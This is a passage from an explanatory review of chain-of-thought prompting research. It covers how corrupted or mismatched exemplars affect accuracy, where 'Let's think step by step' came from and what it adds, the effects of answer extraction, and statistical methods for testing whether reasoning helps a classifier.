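In *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Wang, Min and colleagues (2022) later corrupted the reasoning in the eight original maths exemplars in different ways. In one exemplar, Leah has 32 chocolates, her sister has 42, and they eat 35. The correct chain adds 32 and 42 to get 74, then subtracts 35 to get 39. The invalid chain starts with the sister having 10 more chocolates than Leah, adds 35 to get 45, and subtracts an unexplained 6 to reach 39.

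They tested the same GPT-3 175B model on 800 GSM8K problems, and also tried Flan-PaLM, a version of PaLM whose developers had trained it on worked solutions:

| Exemplars | GPT-3 175B | Flan-PaLM |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only (standard prompting) | 15.4 | 21.8 |
| Valid reasoning | 48.5 | 63.8 |
| Invalid reasoning, right answer | 39.5 | 64.4 |
| Steps in the wrong order | 23.1 | 64.2 |
| Reasoning about something else | 11.0 | 64.5 |

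When the exemplars contained invalid reasoning, GPT-3 still mostly wrote valid chains of its own. Its accuracy fell from 48.5% to 39.5%, which Wang and colleagues describe as keeping more than 80% of its performance. It kept about 73% of the gain over standard prompting, or 24 of the 33 points. Correct logic in the exemplars therefore accounts for the other 9 points.

Order and relevance mattered much more. When the exemplars' reasoning used a different topic and different numbers from their questions, GPT-3 often made the same mistake on the test question and scored below standard prompting. These exemplars also ended in wrong answers to their questions, which made the condition harsher. None of the changes to the exemplars made any real difference for Flan-PaLM. It could already solve such problems in steps, and the exemplars seem only to have prompted it to do so.

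*Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023) reports a similar result on BIG-Bench Hard, a varied set of difficult tasks. On average, exemplars with illogical reasoning did nearly as well as those with valid reasoning and better than those with only answers.

Both results come from prompts with few exemplars. In *Rethinking the Chain-of-Thought*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025) increased the number of faulty exemplars to 40, using open models such as LLaMA3.1-8B. They corrupted either the reasoning or the answer in the exemplars and left the other intact. With four or five exemplars, neither change made much difference. With 40, either one roughly halved accuracy on GSM8K and on a task about dates.

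On the coin-flip task, by contrast, corrupted reasoning hardly affected accuracy, even with many exemplars, while corrupted answers led the model to swap "yes" and "no" systematically. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the small set of labels, which lets the model learn a direct link between inputs and labels. One artificial puzzle is only weak evidence about other two-label tasks, but if they behave the same way, someone writing exemplars for a classifier should check the labels before polishing the reasoning.

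Mistakes in a prompt can improve accuracy if they are marked as mistakes. In *Contrastive Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Chia, Chen and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5-Turbo four exemplars, each with a correct explanation and a wrong one made by shuffling the numbers or names in the correct one. Compared with ordinary worked exemplars, this raised accuracy from 69.2% to 79.0% on GSM8K and from 55.8% to 66.2% on StrategyQA.

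GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 59.4% on StrategyQA with standard prompting. Ordinary worked exemplars lowered its accuracy by 3.6 points, or 18 of the 500 questions. In 2022, GPT-3 175B had gained nothing from chain-of-thought prompting on the same benchmark.

### Worked exemplars in recent models

Like Flan-PaLM, strong recent models depend little on the exemplars. When Cheng and colleagues replaced half the tokens in their maths exemplars with "XXX", Qwen2.5-72B, an open model from 2024, did about as well as before.

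A correct exemplar can still do harm. Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, used eight worked exemplars for ProverQA, a set of logic problems with labels as answers. They added irrelevant facts to the exemplars' questions and shuffled the premises, but left the reasoning and the labels as they were. These are the results on the hard problems:

| Model | No exemplars | Clean worked exemplars | Exemplars with distracting facts |
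|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.0 | 57.8 | 51.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 58.3 | 75.0 | 69.7 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 87.3 | 85.9 | 84.6 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 82.0 | 87.1 | 86.6 |

The distracting facts eliminated the benefit for the smallest model and barely affected the two newest. Gemma-4-31B did best with no exemplars at all. The damage was far greater in sentiment classification, where the exemplars had no reasoning. When Qiu and colleagues replaced 32 ordinary SST-2 exemplars with correctly labelled negated ones, such as "I can't say, given my experience, that this film is wonderful", Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 98.2% to 66.0%. The model probably learned the reversal of sentiment as a rule and applied it to ordinary sentences.

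The evidence on reasoning models conflicts. In *From Harm to Help*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) prompted five smaller reasoning models with solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, choosing as exemplars the ones that best matched each question. Accuracy fell for every model. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, it fell by roughly 6 to 16 points with one exemplar and by up to 35 with three. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions, it fell by 4 to 8 points with three exemplars. The models sometimes mistook a similar-looking problem for the one they were asked to solve and copied its steps.

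*Innate Reasoning is Not Enough* (2025) reports the opposite for a single exemplar. On the 2024 AIME problems, most of the models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (smaller models trained on its outputs) did best or nearly best with exactly one exemplar, and adding more rarely helped. The 32-billion-parameter model's score rose 467% over direct answering, to 5.67 times the baseline, so the baseline was at most about 18%. Much of the disagreement may therefore come from how well the models did without exemplars.

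## Where does "Let's think step by step" come from, and what does it add?

Kojima and colleagues introduced "Let's think step by step" four months after Wei's paper. Researchers had mostly credited the success of chain of thought to few-shot learning, but Kojima's team wanted to show that large models could reason in steps without examples to copy.

In 2021, Reynolds and McDonell tried a similar sentence, "Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps", on simple arithmetic, but they did not measure its effect across different tasks. Kojima and colleagues later used "Let's think step by step" unchanged on twelve datasets and compared it with direct answering on each.

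### How Wei got the credit

Wei's paper does not contain the sentence "Let's think step by step." Wei and colleagues contrast their method with giving instructions, because an instruction adds to a task's input while a chain of thought adds to its output.

The confusion probably comes from the names. Wei and colleagues called their method "chain-of-thought prompting". Kojima and colleagues called theirs "Zero-shot-CoT" and renamed the older one "Few-shot-CoT", so "chain-of-thought prompting" now covers both. "Let's think step by step" is also much easier to quote than a prompt containing eight solved problems. The two groups had close ties as well. Gu, Kojima's co-author, worked in the same Google team as Wei, and Kojima and colleagues thanked Wei and Zhou in their paper for help with the PaLM experiments.

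Later papers often merge the two designs. *Leveraging LLM for Automated Ontology Extraction and Knowledge Graph Generation* (2024) credits Wei with chain-of-thought prompting but describes its conventional form as adding "Let's think step by step" to the end of a prompt. *Lost in the Logic* (2024), a thesis on logic puzzles from a law school admissions test, defines chain-of-thought prompting as telling a model to go step by step and treats exemplars as the "multi-shot" variant. This reverses the order in which the two appeared, although the thesis does cite a separate source for "Let's think step by step." *Unleashing the potential of prompt engineering for large language models* (2023) calls the zero-shot version an "advanced iteration" of the technique, though it is the simpler of the two.

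The mix-up matters because it attaches Wei's results to a prompt that Wei never tested.

### Two prompts for one answer

Worked examples show a model how to reason and how to finish its answer. "Let's think step by step" gives no such guidance, so Kojima and colleagues prompt the model twice.

The first prompt consists of "Q:", the question, "A:" and the sentence. Because the sentence comes after "A:", it is strictly speaking the opening of the answer, and the model continues from there. This may be why it also had some effect on the original GPT-3, which OpenAI had not trained to follow instructions. (That model's accuracy on MultiArith rose from 3.3% to 19.0%.)

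The second prompt consists of the first prompt, the reasoning the model has just written, and an answer phrase. Here is a multiple-choice problem from AQuA going through both stages, with the wording shortened:

| Stage | Text supplied | Text the model writes |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Reasoning | A tank measures 8 m × 6 m × 2.5 m. Its capacity is (A) 120 litres, (B) 1,200 litres, (C) 12,000 litres, (D) 120,000 litres, (E) none of these. Let's think step by step. | The volume is 8 × 6 × 2.5 = 120 cubic metres. A cubic metre is 1,000 litres, so the capacity is 120,000 litres. |
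| 2. Answer | Everything above, followed by "Therefore, among A through E, the answer is" | D |

In the earlier notation, the first stage produces z and the second produces y given x and z. Here the reasoning ends in a quantity, which the second stage matches to a letter.

A simple rule then extracts the answer. For multiple choice, it takes the first capital letter that could be an option; for yes-or-no questions, the first "yes" or "no"; and for arithmetic, the first number. The direct-answering baseline uses the same answer phrase without "Therefore", so the reasoning prompt has no formatting advantage.

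The second prompt pushes the model to answer even if its reasoning is unfinished. Kojima and colleagues capped outputs at 128 tokens for every model except PaLM. In one problem, Wendy sells six chocolate bars at $3 each. The model began to set up an equation, hit the limit mid-sentence, and then answered $12.

### What each comparison isolates

The main experiments used text-davinci-002, the model that Wei and colleagues list as GPT-3 175B. Each cell gives accuracy in per cent on MultiArith, then on GSM8K:

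| | Direct answering | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 17.7 / 10.4 | 78.7 / 40.7 |
| Few-shot (eight exemplars) | 33.8 / 15.6 | 93.0 / 48.7 |

A fifth prompt combined both methods by starting the answer in every worked example with "Let's think step by step." It scored 92.8 on MultiArith and 51.5 on GSM8K.

The zero-shot row shows the effect of adding "Let's think step by step", which raises accuracy by 61.0 points on MultiArith and 30.3 on GSM8K. The few-shot row shows the effect of including reasoning in the exemplars, which adds 33.1 points on GSM8K. The direct-answering column shows the effect of exemplars without reasoning, which add 5.2 points on GSM8K. Reasoning in the exemplars therefore adds about six times as much as the exemplars alone on GSM8K, a larger ratio than on MultiArith.

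The chain-of-thought column is harder to interpret because moving down it both adds exemplars and removes the sentence. The fifth prompt avoids this problem by combining the sentence with the worked exemplars, so the effect of adding each can be measured separately. Adding the exemplars to the sentence raises accuracy by 14.1 points on MultiArith and 10.8 on GSM8K. Adding the sentence to the exemplars lowers accuracy by 0.2 points on MultiArith and raises it by 2.8 on GSM8K.

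So "Let's think step by step" adds little once the exemplars contain reasoning. Even the 2.8-point gain may be noise, since Kojima and colleagues ran each few-shot prompt only once. Their GSM8K score with the eight worked exemplars is 1.8 points higher than Wei's for the same model. On MultiArith, they report 93.0% for few-shot chain of thought in one table and 88.2% in another, without explaining the difference.

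On its own, though, the sentence gives about four fifths of the improvement that eight worked exemplars give over zero-shot direct answering. On GSM8K it does about as well as two worked exemplars, which scored 41.3%.

Worked exemplars seem to help partly by showing the model when to stop. Kojima and colleagues read 50 wrong MultiArith answers produced with "Let's think step by step" and all 42 produced with worked exemplars. An unnecessary extra step caused the error in 10% of the first group and 2.4% of the second. In one problem, 15 people go to a restaurant where adults pay $5 and the 8 children eat free. Prompted with the sentence, the model correctly calculated $35 for the seven adults, then added the 8 children to get $43.

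The sentence did little for small models. GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, responded to one problem by writing "Step 1: Step 2: Step 3:" and so on past 20, with nothing in between. Among the larger models, the sentence sometimes outperformed worked exemplars. With text-davinci-001, an earlier version of the main model, it scored 47.8% on MultiArith, compared with 36.8% for the eight worked exemplars.

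A net gain can also hide many losses. For PaLM 540B on GSM8K, Kojima and colleagues report how often each zero-shot prompt was right:

| | Right with the sentence | Wrong with the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Right when answering directly | 7.7% | 4.8% |
| Wrong when answering directly | 35.3% | 52.1% |

Adding "Let's think step by step" raised PaLM's accuracy on GSM8K from 12.5% to 43.0%, but of the problems PaLM had solved by answering directly, it got more than a third wrong when it reasoned. Some of these errors were glitches in which the sentence caused PaLM to output endless blank lines. The errors hardly matter on GSM8K because PaLM solved so few problems directly. They would matter more in a classification task where direct answers are right 90% of the time, because the model could lose far more right answers and would have few wrong ones to correct.

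### Sixteen phrases

To find out how much the wording matters, Kojima and colleagues tried 16 phrases on MultiArith, again with text-davinci-002. These are eleven of them:

| Type | Phrase | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Encourages reasoning | Let's think step by step. | 78.7 |
| | First, | 77.3 |
| | Let's think about this logically. | 74.5 |
| | Let's think like a detective step by step. | 70.3 |
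| | Let's think | 57.5 |
| | The answer is after the proof. | 45.7 |
| Misleading | Don't think. Just feel. | 18.8 |
| | Let's think step by step but reach an incorrect answer. | 18.7 |
| | By using the fact that the earth is round, | 9.3 |
| Irrelevant | By the way, I found a good restaurant nearby. | 17.5 |
| | It's a beautiful day. | 13.1 |
| None | (direct answering) | 17.7 |

The irrelevant phrases serve as a control because they add text and go through the same two stages. They do not improve on direct answering, so neither the extra words nor the second prompt can explain the gain.

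The word "First," does almost as well as "Let's think step by step", with about eight fewer right answers out of 600. An answer that begins with "First," has to continue with a step. "Let's think" alone leaves more room for error. In a problem about 16 pieces of candy eaten at 8 a day, the model continued it with "about this in terms of days" and concluded that the candy would last 16 days. A phrase's effect seems to depend on whether it makes a sequence of steps the likely continuation.

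The bad phrases' scores include some lucky answers. On the same candy problem, the restaurant phrase led the model to write that the candy would last 2.2 days. The answer stage turned this into 2, which is correct.

All 16 scores come from one model and one arithmetic dataset, so the ranking may not carry over to classification tasks. It also doesn't hold for every arithmetic problem. *Instance-adaptive Zero-shot Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Yuan, Shen and colleagues, 2024) includes a GSM8K question that a model answered correctly after "Don't think. Just feel." and incorrectly after "Let's think step by step."

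### Exemplars from the wrong task

The sentence needs no adapting to the task, whereas exemplars can fail badly if they don't fit. Kojima and colleagues took Wei's worked exemplars for CommonsenseQA, which end in a letter, and put them before arithmetic problems:

| Prompt | AQuA (answer is a letter) | MultiArith (answer is a number) |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot, direct answering | 22.4 | 17.7 |
| Worked exemplars from CommonsenseQA | 31.9 | 27.0 |
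| "Let's think step by step" | 33.5 | 78.7 |
| Worked exemplars from the right task | 39.0 | 88.2 |

The commonsense exemplars gave more than half the benefit of exemplars that matched the task on AQuA, but only about an eighth on MultiArith. In the paper's printed example, the model wrote one sentence with the wrong number and no reasoning.

Kojima and colleagues take this as evidence that models use exemplars mostly to infer the answer format. That can't be the whole explanation, because the same model scored only 24.8% in Wei's experiments with standard exemplars from AQuA itself, which have the right format but no reasoning. For someone building a classifier, the safer conclusion is that worked exemplars borrowed from another task may do worse than "Let's think step by step" alone.

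### The loss on CommonsenseQA

Several of the twelve datasets have labels as answers. Kojima and colleagues scored each of these twice, once with an answer phrase suited to the format and once with the plain "The answer is" (preceded by "Therefore" after reasoning). Each cell gives accuracy with direct answering, then with the sentence:

| Task | Suited answer phrase | Plain answer phrase |
|---|---|---|
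| Coin flip (yes/no) | 12.8 → 91.4 | 53.8 → 87.8 |
| Shuffled objects (three options) | 31.3 → 52.4 | 29.7 → 52.9 |
| Date understanding (six options) | 49.3 → 67.5 | 33.6 → 61.8 |
| AQuA (five options) | 22.4 → 33.5 | 22.4 → 31.9 |
| CommonsenseQA (five options) | 68.8 → 64.6 | 72.6 → 64.0 |

StrategyQA, the other commonsense task, showed no real gain once the baseline had a workable answer phrase. The four tasks that improved all involve calculating or keeping track of something, such as who holds which ball after three swaps. CommonsenseQA questions mostly require choosing the best of several plausible options.

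The loss on CommonsenseQA is 4.2 points, or about 51 of the 1,221 questions, and it doubles to 8.6 points with the plain answer phrase. Kojima and colleagues were not surprised, because they took Wei's worked exemplars to have given LaMDA no gain on commonsense tasks. Wei's full tables show small gains for LaMDA, however. The GPT-3 175B result is a better precedent because it is for the same model, and worked exemplars also lowered its accuracy on CommonsenseQA, by 6.0 points.

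Kojima and colleagues also argue that the score understates the quality of the reasoning, which was often sensible even when the label was wrong. One question asks where a well-used toy car is likely to be. The model reasoned that toy cars are found in a child's room and that a child's room is in a house, so it answered "house". Each step is true, but the official answer is "child's room", which the model had chosen when it answered directly. They read 50 wrong answers and attributed 62% to commonsense mistakes and 28% to logical mistakes.

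In other cases the model did not choose a single option. When asked what is necessary for getting in shape, it listed exercise, diet and sleep, and then answered "B, C, and D". When asked what would satisfy someone's curiosity, it gave a reason in favor of every option and answered "A, B, C, D, or E".

The scoring rule counted both of these as correct because it takes only the first letter, which happened to be right. Among 50 answers scored as correct, 22% came with faulty reasoning, and Kojima and colleagues say that the main cause was this failure to choose. If the sample is typical, about 14 of the 64.6 points come from answers with faulty reasoning, though 50 answers allow only a rough estimate. A rule that rejected lists of letters would probably have made the loss larger. This complicates their defence of the reasoning, because reasoning that supports all five options may be sensible,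 but a classification task requires choosing one.

### The search for better phrases

Kojima and colleagues left open how to find better phrases automatically. *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (November 2022) used a language model to generate candidates. The best was "Let's work this out in a step by step way to be sure we ..." Compared with "Let's think step by step", it raised text-davinci-002's accuracy from 78.7% to 82.0% on MultiArith and from 40.7% to 43.0% on GSM8K.

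Later phrases include "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step", which Zhao and colleagues mention, and one for long documents that begins "Walk me through this context in manageable parts step by step", which Schulhoff and colleagues list. Most of the successful phrases keep the words "step by step". *Which Words Matter Most in Zero-Shot Prompts?* (2025) uses variants that replace those words with "bit-by-bit", "piecemeal" or "slowly", or leave them out.

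Yuan and colleagues chose a phrase for each question instead of looking for one best phrase. They measured how strongly the model drew on the question while processing the phrase, and on both the question and the phrase while writing its reasoning. In a sample of 100 GSM8K answers, these links were stronger on average when the answer was right. One version of their method tries phrases in turn until the links are strong enough, and the other runs every phrase and takes a vote among the answers with the strongest links. Accuracy rose by 2 to 4% over the best single phrase, on open models such as LLaMA-3-8B. Some of the second version's gain may come from voting. In Kojima's experiments, self-consistency, which also votes but uses only the original sentence, raised PaLM's accuracy on GSM8K from 43.0% to 70.1%, far more than any change of wording achieved.

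## How can one tell whether reasoning helped a classifier?

The basic experiment is to run one model twice on the same items, once answering directly and once with a chain of thought, and change nothing else. In practice, other things often change too, and some can move accuracy by tens of points.

### What to hold fixed

The prompts with and without reasoning need the same label list, the same definitions, and the same exemplars in the same order. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) gave Qwen3-8B, a small open model, the same five exemplars in five different orders. The model's accuracy on 1,000 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, ranged from 35.8% to 69.8%.

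The model version must also stay the same, which is hard to guarantee with commercial models. Burnham (2023), in *Stance Detection*, a guide for political scientists, warns that researchers cannot archive them. Comparing a new chain-of-thought score with someone else's year-old direct-answering score is therefore risky. The software that runs the model can also affect accuracy. Verma cites a survey by Pape and colleagues in which one reasoning model's accuracy on GSM8K varied by 16.6 points across five such programs.

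Prompts with and without chain of thought should use the same decoding method, but an identical limit on output length can be unfair. Qwen3-8B scored 0.08% on GSM8K when Verma limited it to 8 tokens and 93.18% with 1,024 tokens. Eight tokens are enough for a sentiment label but not for a chain of thought, so the limit should be high enough that almost no output reaches it under either prompt.

The most common mistake is probably to compare worked exemplars with zero-shot direct answering, which changes two things at once. Sprague and colleagues ran all four prompts of the grid on StrategyQA. These are the accuracies of Mistral 7B, another small open model:

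| | Direct answering | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| **Zero-shot** | 55.8 | 66.1 |
| **Six exemplars** | 72.0 | 70.7 |

Adding both exemplars and reasoning (top left to bottom right) gives a gain of 14.9 points. Exemplars alone give a gain of 16.2, so adding reasoning to them loses 1.3. Without exemplars, reasoning gives a gain of 10.3. Its effect on this model therefore depends on whether the prompt includes exemplars, which the diagonal comparison doesn't show.

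Sprague and colleagues' survey of 110 papers may include some diagonal comparisons, because where a paper tried several prompts, they took the best chain-of-thought score and the best direct-answering score, whether each was zero-shot or few-shot.

### A gain of 42 points that depends on one phrase

StrategyQA is also the clearest case of a result that depends on answer extraction. Kojima and colleagues asked text-davinci-002 all 2,290 questions with two different answer phrases:

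| Answer phrase | Direct answering | "Let's think step by step" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The answer (Yes or No) is" | 12.7 | 54.8 | +42.1 |
| "The answer is" | 54.3 | 52.3 | −2.0 |

Reasoning seems to add about 960 correct answers with the first phrase and lose about 46 with the second. The reasoning scores are only 2.5 points apart, so nearly all the difference between these two results comes from the baseline.

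A score of 12.7% on yes-or-no questions can't reflect what the model knew. If it had answered "yes" or "no" every time, swapping its answers would have made it right 87.3% of the time. Most of its outputs probably contained neither word. If its usable answers were as accurate as they were with the plain phrase (54.3%), only about 23% of its outputs contained a usable answer (12.7 / 54.3).

When each method uses its better phrase, reasoning raises accuracy from 54.3% to 54.8%, a gain of about 11 questions. Both scores are close to guessing, so there is no good evidence that reasoning helped this model on this task. The coin-flip baseline had the same problem, but a gain of 34 points remains there after the switch to the plain phrase.

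### Extraction in newer models

Extraction rules still cause errors of this size. Verma saved one set of Qwen3-8B's outputs on GSM8K and scored it with three rules. Taking the last number gave 90.37%, and taking the number after a set marker gave 87.87%. A looser rule, which looked for equals signs and phrases such as "answer is", gave 54.59% because it sometimes picked up a number from the middle of the working. Direct answers have no working, so these errors make reasoning look less accurate than it is.

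Scoring answers by letter probability can distort the direct-answering baseline. Verma had Qwen3-14B write out its answers to MMLU questions and extracted the letters, which gave an accuracy of 77.2%. Comparing the letters' probabilities at the first position of the reply gave 21.1%, because the chat format did not reliably put the letter there. The same mismatch lowered accuracy by 12.6 points for Llama-3.1-8B and only 1.6 points for Mistral-7B. A researcher who used probability scoring for the baseline would find a large gain from reasoning on some models and almost none on others.

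Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, suspect that rigid scoring causes much of the reported sensitivity of language models to prompt wording. They tried 12 prompt templates on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions. When they scored Gemma-2 by the probabilities of the options, its accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When a second model compared each response with the correct answer, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. On mathematics problems, a script that recognised equivalent expressions was about as stable as the judge model, so rules can work as well as a judge if they are good enough.

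*Finding Answers in Thought Matters* (Jo, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared five rules for extracting reasoning models' answers on MMLU. Under the strictest rule, Qwen3-8B scored higher than the 14B and 32B versions. In one output, a rule that looked for the last single capital letter found a "C" that was a unit of measurement. The researchers then gave each model its own output again, followed by "Answer:", much like Kojima's second prompt. This raised scores by 1.2 to 5.0 points over the best rule for each model, with the larger Qwen models now scoring higher than the smaller ones. However, the new answer can differ from the one the model had already stated.

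Checking responses by hand shows how reliably a rule extracts answers. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) reports a check of 200 responses, in which the rules extracted 98.5% of the answers correctly. That is a good result, but a 1.5% error rate under only one of the two prompts could still create or hide a one-point effect, so it is worth checking a sample from each prompt separately.

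### Outputs with no usable label

Some outputs contain no label that any rule could find. Sprague and colleagues adjusted their prompts and rules to keep such outputs rare, and report how many remained. In two cases the rate differs a lot between the prompts:

| | Direct answering | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B on CommonsenseQA: accuracy | 74.9 | 68.5 |
| Outputs with no usable label | 1.1% | 8.6% |
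| Gemma 2 9B on StrategyQA: accuracy | 66.4 | 73.7 |
| Outputs with no usable label | 11.7% | 0.3% |

If outputs without a label were counted as wrong, Llama's accuracy on the outputs with a label would be 75.7% without reasoning and 74.9% with it, so its loss from reasoning would shrink from 6.4 points to 0.8. Gemma's accuracy would be 75.2% without reasoning and 73.9% with it, so its gain of 7.3 points would become a loss of 1.3.

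Leaving out the unusable outputs can also distort the comparison, because the two prompts fail on different items and may fail on the hardest ones. A missing label is an error for someone who needs every message labeled, but mostly noise for someone who wants to know whether reasoning leads to better choices. Reporting accuracy with and without the unusable outputs, along with the failure rates, serves both readers.

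Biasing the output towards valid labels can prevent these failures. Burnham raised the scores of the label tokens for direct answering in a task about whether texts support Donald Trump. GPT-3.5's accuracy stayed at 81%, but its F1 score rose from 0.73 to 0.81. Applying the bias to every token would ruin a chain of thought, so a fair test would apply it only to the final label, under both prompts. Burnham could not score one open model, Zephyr 7B, with chain of thought because it never followed the requested answer template.

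### Repaired and spoiled answers

Once the scoring is sound, the change in accuracy depends on two rates. Let a be the share of items that the model gets right by direct answering. Reasoning repairs a share r of the errors and spoils a share h of the correct answers. The errors make up 1 − a of the items, so repairs add r(1 − a) to accuracy, and spoiled answers subtract ha:

change in accuracy = r(1 − a) − ha

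A hypothetical classifier labels 940 of 1,000 messages correctly when it answers directly. With reasoning, it corrects 20 of its 60 errors but gets 30 of the 940 previously correct answers wrong. Its direct accuracy is a = 0.94, the share of errors corrected is r = 20/60 = 0.333, and the share of correct answers lost is h = 30/940 = 0.032. Accuracy changes by 0.02 − 0.03 = −0.01, a loss of one percentage point.

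This classifier is about ten times as likely to repair a given error as to spoil a given correct answer, and it still loses accuracy, because it has so few errors to repair. Setting the change to zero gives the accuracy at which reasoning stops paying:

a = r / (r + h)

Here that is 91.3%. With the same two rates, a classifier that started at 50% would gain 15 points.

Real rates vary with the task. Kojima's figures for PaLM on GSM8K, given earlier, imply that reasoning corrected 40% of the wrong answers and made 38% of the correct ones wrong. Accuracy rose only because PaLM had solved so few problems without reasoning. On an easy task, h would presumably be much lower, because correct answers are less often lucky guesses.

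To find out how many answers reasoning corrected and how many it spoiled, the experimenter has to save the result for every item under both prompts, with and without reasoning. Comparing overall accuracy gives only the net change. A loss of ten correct answers could mean that reasoning corrected 20 and spoiled 30, or that it corrected none and spoiled 10.

### Could the loss be chance?

McNemar's test uses those saved results. It ignores the items that are right under both prompts or wrong under both, since they don't help show which prompt is more accurate. If reasoning made no difference on average, each remaining item would be equally likely to be a repair or a spoiled answer. The test therefore calculates how often 50 tosses of a fair coin would split at least as unevenly as 20 to 30.

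With b repaired and c spoiled answers, the test statistic is (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c), in the version that *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) uses to compare two ways of scoring a model. For the invented classifier:

(|20 − 30| − 1)² / (20 + 30) = 81 / 50 = 1.62

The value of 1.62 is below 3.84, the usual threshold for significance at the 5% level. It corresponds to a p-value of about 0.20, so chance alone would produce a split this uneven about one time in five. The exact version of the test calculates the coin-toss probability directly and also gives 0.20. *MameLoshnLM* (2026), a paper about a Yiddish model, describes this version, and software such as the Python library *evalci* (2026) uses it when fewer than 25 items changed.

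The loss could therefore be due to chance, but the test doesn't show that reasoning is harmless. An approximate 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.4 points to a gain of 0.4. Of the 50 changed items, at least 33 would have to change in the same direction for the result to be significant. If the same rates held on 3,000 messages, with 60 repaired and 90 spoiled, the one-point loss would be significant.

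The 2.0-point drop on StrategyQA under the plain phrase would be statistically significant only if fewer than about 530 of the 2,290 answers had changed between right and wrong. Both sets of answers are close to guessing, so more than that probably changed.

Large studies also need to correct for the number of comparisons they make. Testing 14 models on 20 datasets gives 280 comparisons, and about 14 of them would pass the 5% threshold by chance even if reasoning never mattered. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, compared six models on 1,497 shared questions. He concludes that claims about their ranking need both this correction and pairing by question. His method also allows for related questions, which in a classification test might be several tweets from one conversation.

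### Rare labels

McNemar's test treats every error alike, so it can miss what happens to a rare label. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 messages are sarcastic. By direct answering, the classifier finds 50 of them and wrongly flags 10 sincere ones, which makes 940 correct labels. Here are two ways in which reasoning could repair 20 answers and spoil 30:

| | Direct answering | Reasoning finds more sarcasm | Reasoning finds less sarcasm |
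|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcastic messages found | 50 | 70 | 30 |
| Sincere messages flagged | 10 | 40 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 94.0% | 93.0% | 93.0% |
| Macro-F1 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.71 |

Accuracy and the result of McNemar's test are the same in both cases, but macro-F1 rises slightly in one and falls sharply in the other. An experimenter can test a change in macro-F1 with a bootstrap, which involves drawing 1,000 messages at random from the test set, with replacement, recalculating both macro-F1 scores, and repeating this many times to see how much the difference varies.

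The choice of measure affected Burnham's results too. With chain of thought, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 89% to 87% and its F1 score from 0.88 to 0.85. But its Matthews correlation coefficient, which measures how closely the predicted labels follow the true ones, stayed at 0.78. Choosing the measure before looking at the results is safest.

### Repeated runs

The 20 and 30 would change if the experimenter ran the test again. Sampling makes outputs vary, and even greedy decoding is not perfectly repeatable. When Verma changed only the attention backend, software that carries out part of the model's calculation, the generated text changed on 39 to 55% of prompts. Not every change in the text changes the label, but two runs can diverge at more places in a long chain than in a one-word answer.

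As a control, the experimenter can run the direct-answering prompt twice. If those two runs disagree on 30 messages, many of the 50 changes in the main comparison may have nothing to do with reasoning. With several runs of each prompt, the experimenter can average each message's results under each prompt and compare the two averages. *evalci* includes a suitable permutation test, which randomly flips the sign of each message's difference many times to see how large a total difference chance would produce.

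Few-shot runs should also cover several exemplar orders, testing both prompts with each order. The wording of the step-by-step instruction may matter less. Sprague and colleagues tried four common versions with Llama 3.1 8B on seven datasets and found little difference on average.

### Direct prompts that produce reasoning

Many chat models write out their reasoning unless the prompt forbids it, and Sprague and colleagues note that ChatGPT and Llama 3.1 do so by default on reasoning problems. A "direct" baseline may therefore contain chains of thought. If 40% of its outputs do, and those chains work as well as the ones in the chain-of-thought condition, a true gain of 10 points will be measured as 6.

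Sprague and colleagues checked whether the model reasoned before answering by recording where the answer began. For Llama 3.1 70B on CommonsenseQA, it began on average at character 8 under the direct prompt and at character 1,237 under the chain-of-thought prompt. A few long outputs can go unnoticed in an average, so it helps to count those as well. The answer's position also shows when a model given the chain-of-thought prompt states its label first and justifies it afterwards. With reasoning models, the reasoning may be hidden, so the experimenter has to look at the total number of tokens generated.

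### Matching the amount of computation

Even in a clean comparison, chain of thought uses more computation than direct answering. In Burnham's test, labelling 2,135 short texts with GPT-4 cost $12.52 with direct answering and $38.62 with chain of thought, which would have paid for three direct answers per text.

Sprague and colleagues argue that a fair comparison would give both methods the same amount of computation, for example by combining the direct answers from several prompts. The prompts must differ in wording or exemplar order, because greedy decoding would almost always give the same answer to the same prompt. On a two-label task, a majority vote of three prompts that were each 94% accurate would be right 99% of the time if their errors were independent, but only 94% of the time if they all made the same errors. Prompts for the same model are likely to share many errors, so the vote's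 actual accuracy has to be measured.

Matching the two conditions matters just as much when chain-of-thought prompting uses self-consistency. Comparing forty sampled chains with one direct answer would mix the effect of reasoning with the effect of voting. A fairer baseline would be a vote among direct answers that uses the same total compute.

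## Which tasks and which models gain from step-by-step prompting?

Few published comparisons of chain of thought with direct answering give both methods the same amount of computation, but many comparisons exist. Sprague and colleagues searched all 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences, one on machine learning and two on language processing, and collected 1,218 comparisons from 110 of them. Chain of thought raised scores by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks (such as sorting words or tracking a coin through several flips), 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic.

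With reasoning, the average score rose from 45.5 to 56.9 across these three kinds of task, but only from 56.1 to 56.8 across all other tasks. This fits Wei's expectation that hard problems with several steps would gain the most.

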